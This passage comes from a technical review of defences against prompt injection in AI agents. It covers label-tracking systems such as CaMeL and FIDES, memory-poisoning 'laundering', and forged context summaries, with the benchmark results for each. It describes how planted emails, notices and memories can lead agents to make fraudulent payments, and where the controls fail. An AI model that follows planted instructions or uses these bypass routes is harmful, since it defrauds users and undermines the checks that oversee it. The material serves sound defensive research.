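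A restricted answer can still be false. For example, the sender of an email can make the quarantined model report that an invoice is due when none is. A series of restricted answers can also convey a lot of information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, messages, so a careful policy would limit the number of answers. Costa and colleagues did not use restricted answers in their tests.

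### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with malicious instructions planted in the data. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. (The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them.) The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

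| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The average score fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, and using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. But many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

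CaMeL shows a similar loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7% of runs without policy checks and 37.5% with them. With the checks on, no attack succeeded in any completed run. Because there were only 16 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 37.5% figure is wide, from 11% to 64%, but a second model also dropped, from 70.8% to 37.5%.

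Writing the plan first provides much of the protection, even without label checks. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain. *SPA* (2026) tests a system that also plans first, using all of AgentDojo. Without label checks, four of 949 attacks succeeded. Adding the checks stopped those four but cut task completion from 53% to 29%.

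One exception is a banking task that tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' tests without policy checks, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program with an instruction for each tool. The attacker could then choose among them through the file, and two attacks succeeded this way.

AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against an attacker who adapts, by having a model rewrite the planted text after seeing which versions worked. The attack success rate on one model rose from zero to 28% against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions. CaMeL remained the most effective of the ten defences overall, since rewording a sentence doesn't change its label. It also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

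### Mistakes in the tracking software

These guarantees hold only if the software never loses a label, and Garby and colleagues found several ways that CaMeL loses them. For example, when a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted. In the invoice case, this could make an account number from the email appear trusted.

Labelling can also fail when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a value to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the software never labels the value as secret. A later step can then send out the "yes", which reveals that the balance is high.

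Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that it doesn't have this class of fault. The proof assumes that the developer labels the sources correctly and puts a check on every sensitive tool. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies but deliberately doesn't track what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions, because preventing those inferences too would forbid too much.

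### When almost everything becomes untrusted

The lowest-level rule can only lower trust, so over a long task more data become untrusted and the software permits fewer actions. Researchers call this label creep. In SPA's tests, about 53% of runs with label checks stopped because a check failed, typically when the agent tried to use a tool's untrusted output as input to a more trusted tool.

Garby and colleagues let their agent's plan raise the trust level of particular data, a step called endorsement. The agent must write the endorsement into its plan before it sees any outside data, so an attacker can't use planted text to add one. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking runs with all checks on, twice the share that CaMeL completed. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

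Both successful attacks used the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. No trust label can distinguish the genuine file from the false one, because the user had authorized whatever the file contained. Without endorsement, the software blocked this attack, but it would have blocked the genuine payment too.

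Requests that leave the choice of action to a document are risky in general. In Ma and colleagues' tests of undefended GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time with such requests, and 43–64% of the time when the user named the action. If a clerk writes "pay Northgate Linen", the software can check the action against the request, but it has almost nothing to check against if the clerk writes "deal with my inbox".

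A system can also help the agent recover after an action is blocked. *APPA* (2026) reports that an agent with this kind of help completed 64–77% of its tasks, and none of 720 attacks against it succeeded. With a looser policy, similar agents completed 90–92.5% of their tasks, but 30–39.5% of attacks succeeded.

*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced each tool call and drops the labels of the rest. This reduced label creep, and a policy similar to FIDES's still blocked all 34 attacks in the test. With so few attacks, their true success rate could be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. A wrong estimate can also drop a label that mattered, so the protection is again probabilistic.

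### Approvals that nobody reads

When a label check fails, the software can ask the user to approve the action instead of refusing it. This helps only if the user reads the request, and people who see many requests tend to approve them without thinking. Many agents already ask before every consequential action, so labels should be judged by whether they increase or reduce the number of requests.

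Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals that different agents would need on AgentDojo. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by letting the planner know the policies in advance and ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. The figures are for o3-mini.

| Agent | Approvals needed, all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
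|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Labels reduced the number of interruptions by up to two-thirds, but no real users took part. Kolluri and colleagues instead assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack.

Endorsing a whole document also means that one careless click can do more harm. In the paper's example, an email contains a list of ten jobs, and one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Suppose the email is malicious and the user carelessly approves 10% of requests. A single endorsement gives a 10% chance that all ten harmful actions go ahead, while separate approvals give a 65% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The expected number of harmful actions is one either way, but someone who has to answer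 ten questions will probably read them less carefully.

### How a stored note loses its label

An assistant with a memory can act on an email weeks after reading it. If the software doesn't store the email's trust label with any note the assistant saves about it, the label's protection ends with the session. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways an untrusted claim can come to look trusted and calls them laundering.

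Suppose an attacker sends an email falsely stating that Northgate has changed its bank account. The assistant might summarize the email in a note, which then looks like the assistant's own knowledge. A trusted tool might repeat the claim, for example if the accounting software returns a comment field where someone pasted the email. Or the attacker might send three emails with the same account number, so that they appear to confirm one another.

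Louck's remedy fixes each item's origin when the software writes it to memory, based on the channel the item came through. Anything made from the item inherits that origin, including the assistant's notes and the output of a tool that received it. An untrusted value can lead to an action only if two independent trusted sources support it, such as an internal register and a confirmation from the bank, or if the user approves that specific action. Further copies of the email do not count as support. The user's approval covers one tool, one recipient and one amount, and can be used only once.

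Louck checked this rule by having software search every possible sequence of events in a formal model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. The search found successful attacks against rules that judge a memory by its content or by an erasable record of what it came from, and also when the model did not fix origins at the time of writing. The proposed rule was safe in all 3,270 states that the model could reach. Louck also argues that the result holds for any number of memories, but part of that argument is by hand.

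The tests used eight language models and Louck's own benchmark. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead.

| Defence | Claim planted directly | Laundered claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing what a memory came from | 0% | 47% |
| Labels within one session only | 84% | 68% |
| Origin fixed at writing | 0% | 0% |

The rate was also 68% with no defence, so two of the older approaches did nothing against laundering. Louck describes the session-only defence as similar to CaMeL and FIDES, but it is a simple rule that assumes everything in memory is clean. The result therefore shows what happens if a developer doesn't carry labels into memory, but it doesn't measure CaMeL or FIDES.

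The 0% attack success rate follows largely from the set-up. The benchmark gives every item its correct origin, and the rule refuses any untrusted value that lacks support, so only a programming error could have let an attack succeed. In a real system, labels can be wrong. When Louck let the attacker control one trusted source, no attack succeeded, but control of two independent sources raised the rate to 67%. Requiring three sources brought it back to zero. The software must also work out which memory a value came from. One of Louck's supporting studies did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade.

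The rule allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. Louck did not measure how often two such sources exist in practice. Northgate's new account might not have them, in which case the clerk would have to approve the payment.

### A summary in the user's place

The user's words can lose their label within a single conversation. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process, the agent's software has a model summarize it and continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 of these automatic summaries in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a user message, so text from an attacker's document could appear to come from the user.

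This defeats defences such as Progent, which derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request. Progent normally does so once per session, but that list rarely fits later requests. Agents completed the second task in seven of 60 sessions with a fixed list, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new list for each request. But Progent derives a new list from whatever text is now in place of the user's request.

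In one experiment, a user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After the context was compressed into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The list derived from the summary permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), while the list derived from the user's own messages never did. When a stronger model wrote the lists, the rate for the summary-derived list fell to 59%.

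The models that wrote the summaries were good at spotting planted commands. In a separate test, they marked 219 of 220 as suspicious. They seldom marked a bare account number, because genuine notices contain those too. Fei and colleagues prove that any check that sees only the text has this weakness:

P(permit a genuine record) − P(permit a forged one) ≤ D.

D measures how much genuine and forged records differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinguishable. Suppose 90% of genuine notices and 30% of forged ones have a reference number, and they are otherwise alike. D is then 0.6, so a check that accepts 90% of genuine notices must accept at least 30% of forged ones. An attacker who copies the format exactly reduces D to 0.

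Their remedy lets the agent keep reading the summary but gives the permission software only the user's messages, each with a cryptographic tag added on arrival. The software checks that the messages are unaltered, complete and in order. Otherwise, an attacker could replay an old payment request out of order or leave out a cancellation. If any check fails, the agent may not take any action.

In 40 attacked sessions, seven of the attacker's actions succeeded without this gate, and none succeeded with it while the agent worked from the summary. The agent completed 27 tasks when it had the full conversation, but 19 when the software presented the summary as a tool's output. Fei and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and have not yet built the gate into a product. The gate can't help when the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives. CaMeL, which attaches authority to individual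 values rather than to the request, let through three of 36 attacks after compression.

OpenAI has adopted part of this idea. Since 15 October 2026, its Guardian, which reviews Codex's actions against what the user authorized, has treated summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues wrote a false payment request into a saved summary and tested Guardian versions from before and after the change. The earlier version approved five of 33 payments, and the later version approved none. Their own imitation of OpenAI's filter still accepted old user messages that an attacker had copied into a file the agent could edit. None of these studies reports that a commercial product uses CaMeL or FIDES.

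### False answers that trigger no action

All these systems control actions, but a false belief may never lead to an action. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as harmless by default. Louck found that planted memories continued to bias answers under every defence, including the new one. Karunanidhi's false memories would also get past these controls, because telling a user that they have 15 playlists involves no tool call.

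This is a serious gap for the medication assistant, which mainly gives advice. If a forged letter leads it to tell a pharmacist that a patient tolerates penicillin, the software has no action to block, because the pharmacist takes the dangerous step outside the system. A policy could forbid answers based on untrusted text, but like a high trust weight in a memory search, it would also hide genuine letters.

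Louck suggests showing the origin of untrusted information with the answer. The pharmacist could then see that the claim came from an outside letter and check it against the patient's record. But under the lowest-level rule, one outside letter among 50 retrieved passages would mark the entire answer as untrusted, and the pharmacist would see the same warning on most answers. Marking individual sentences would be more useful, but the software would have to trace each sentence to its source passage, and it can only estimate the source of text a model has written.
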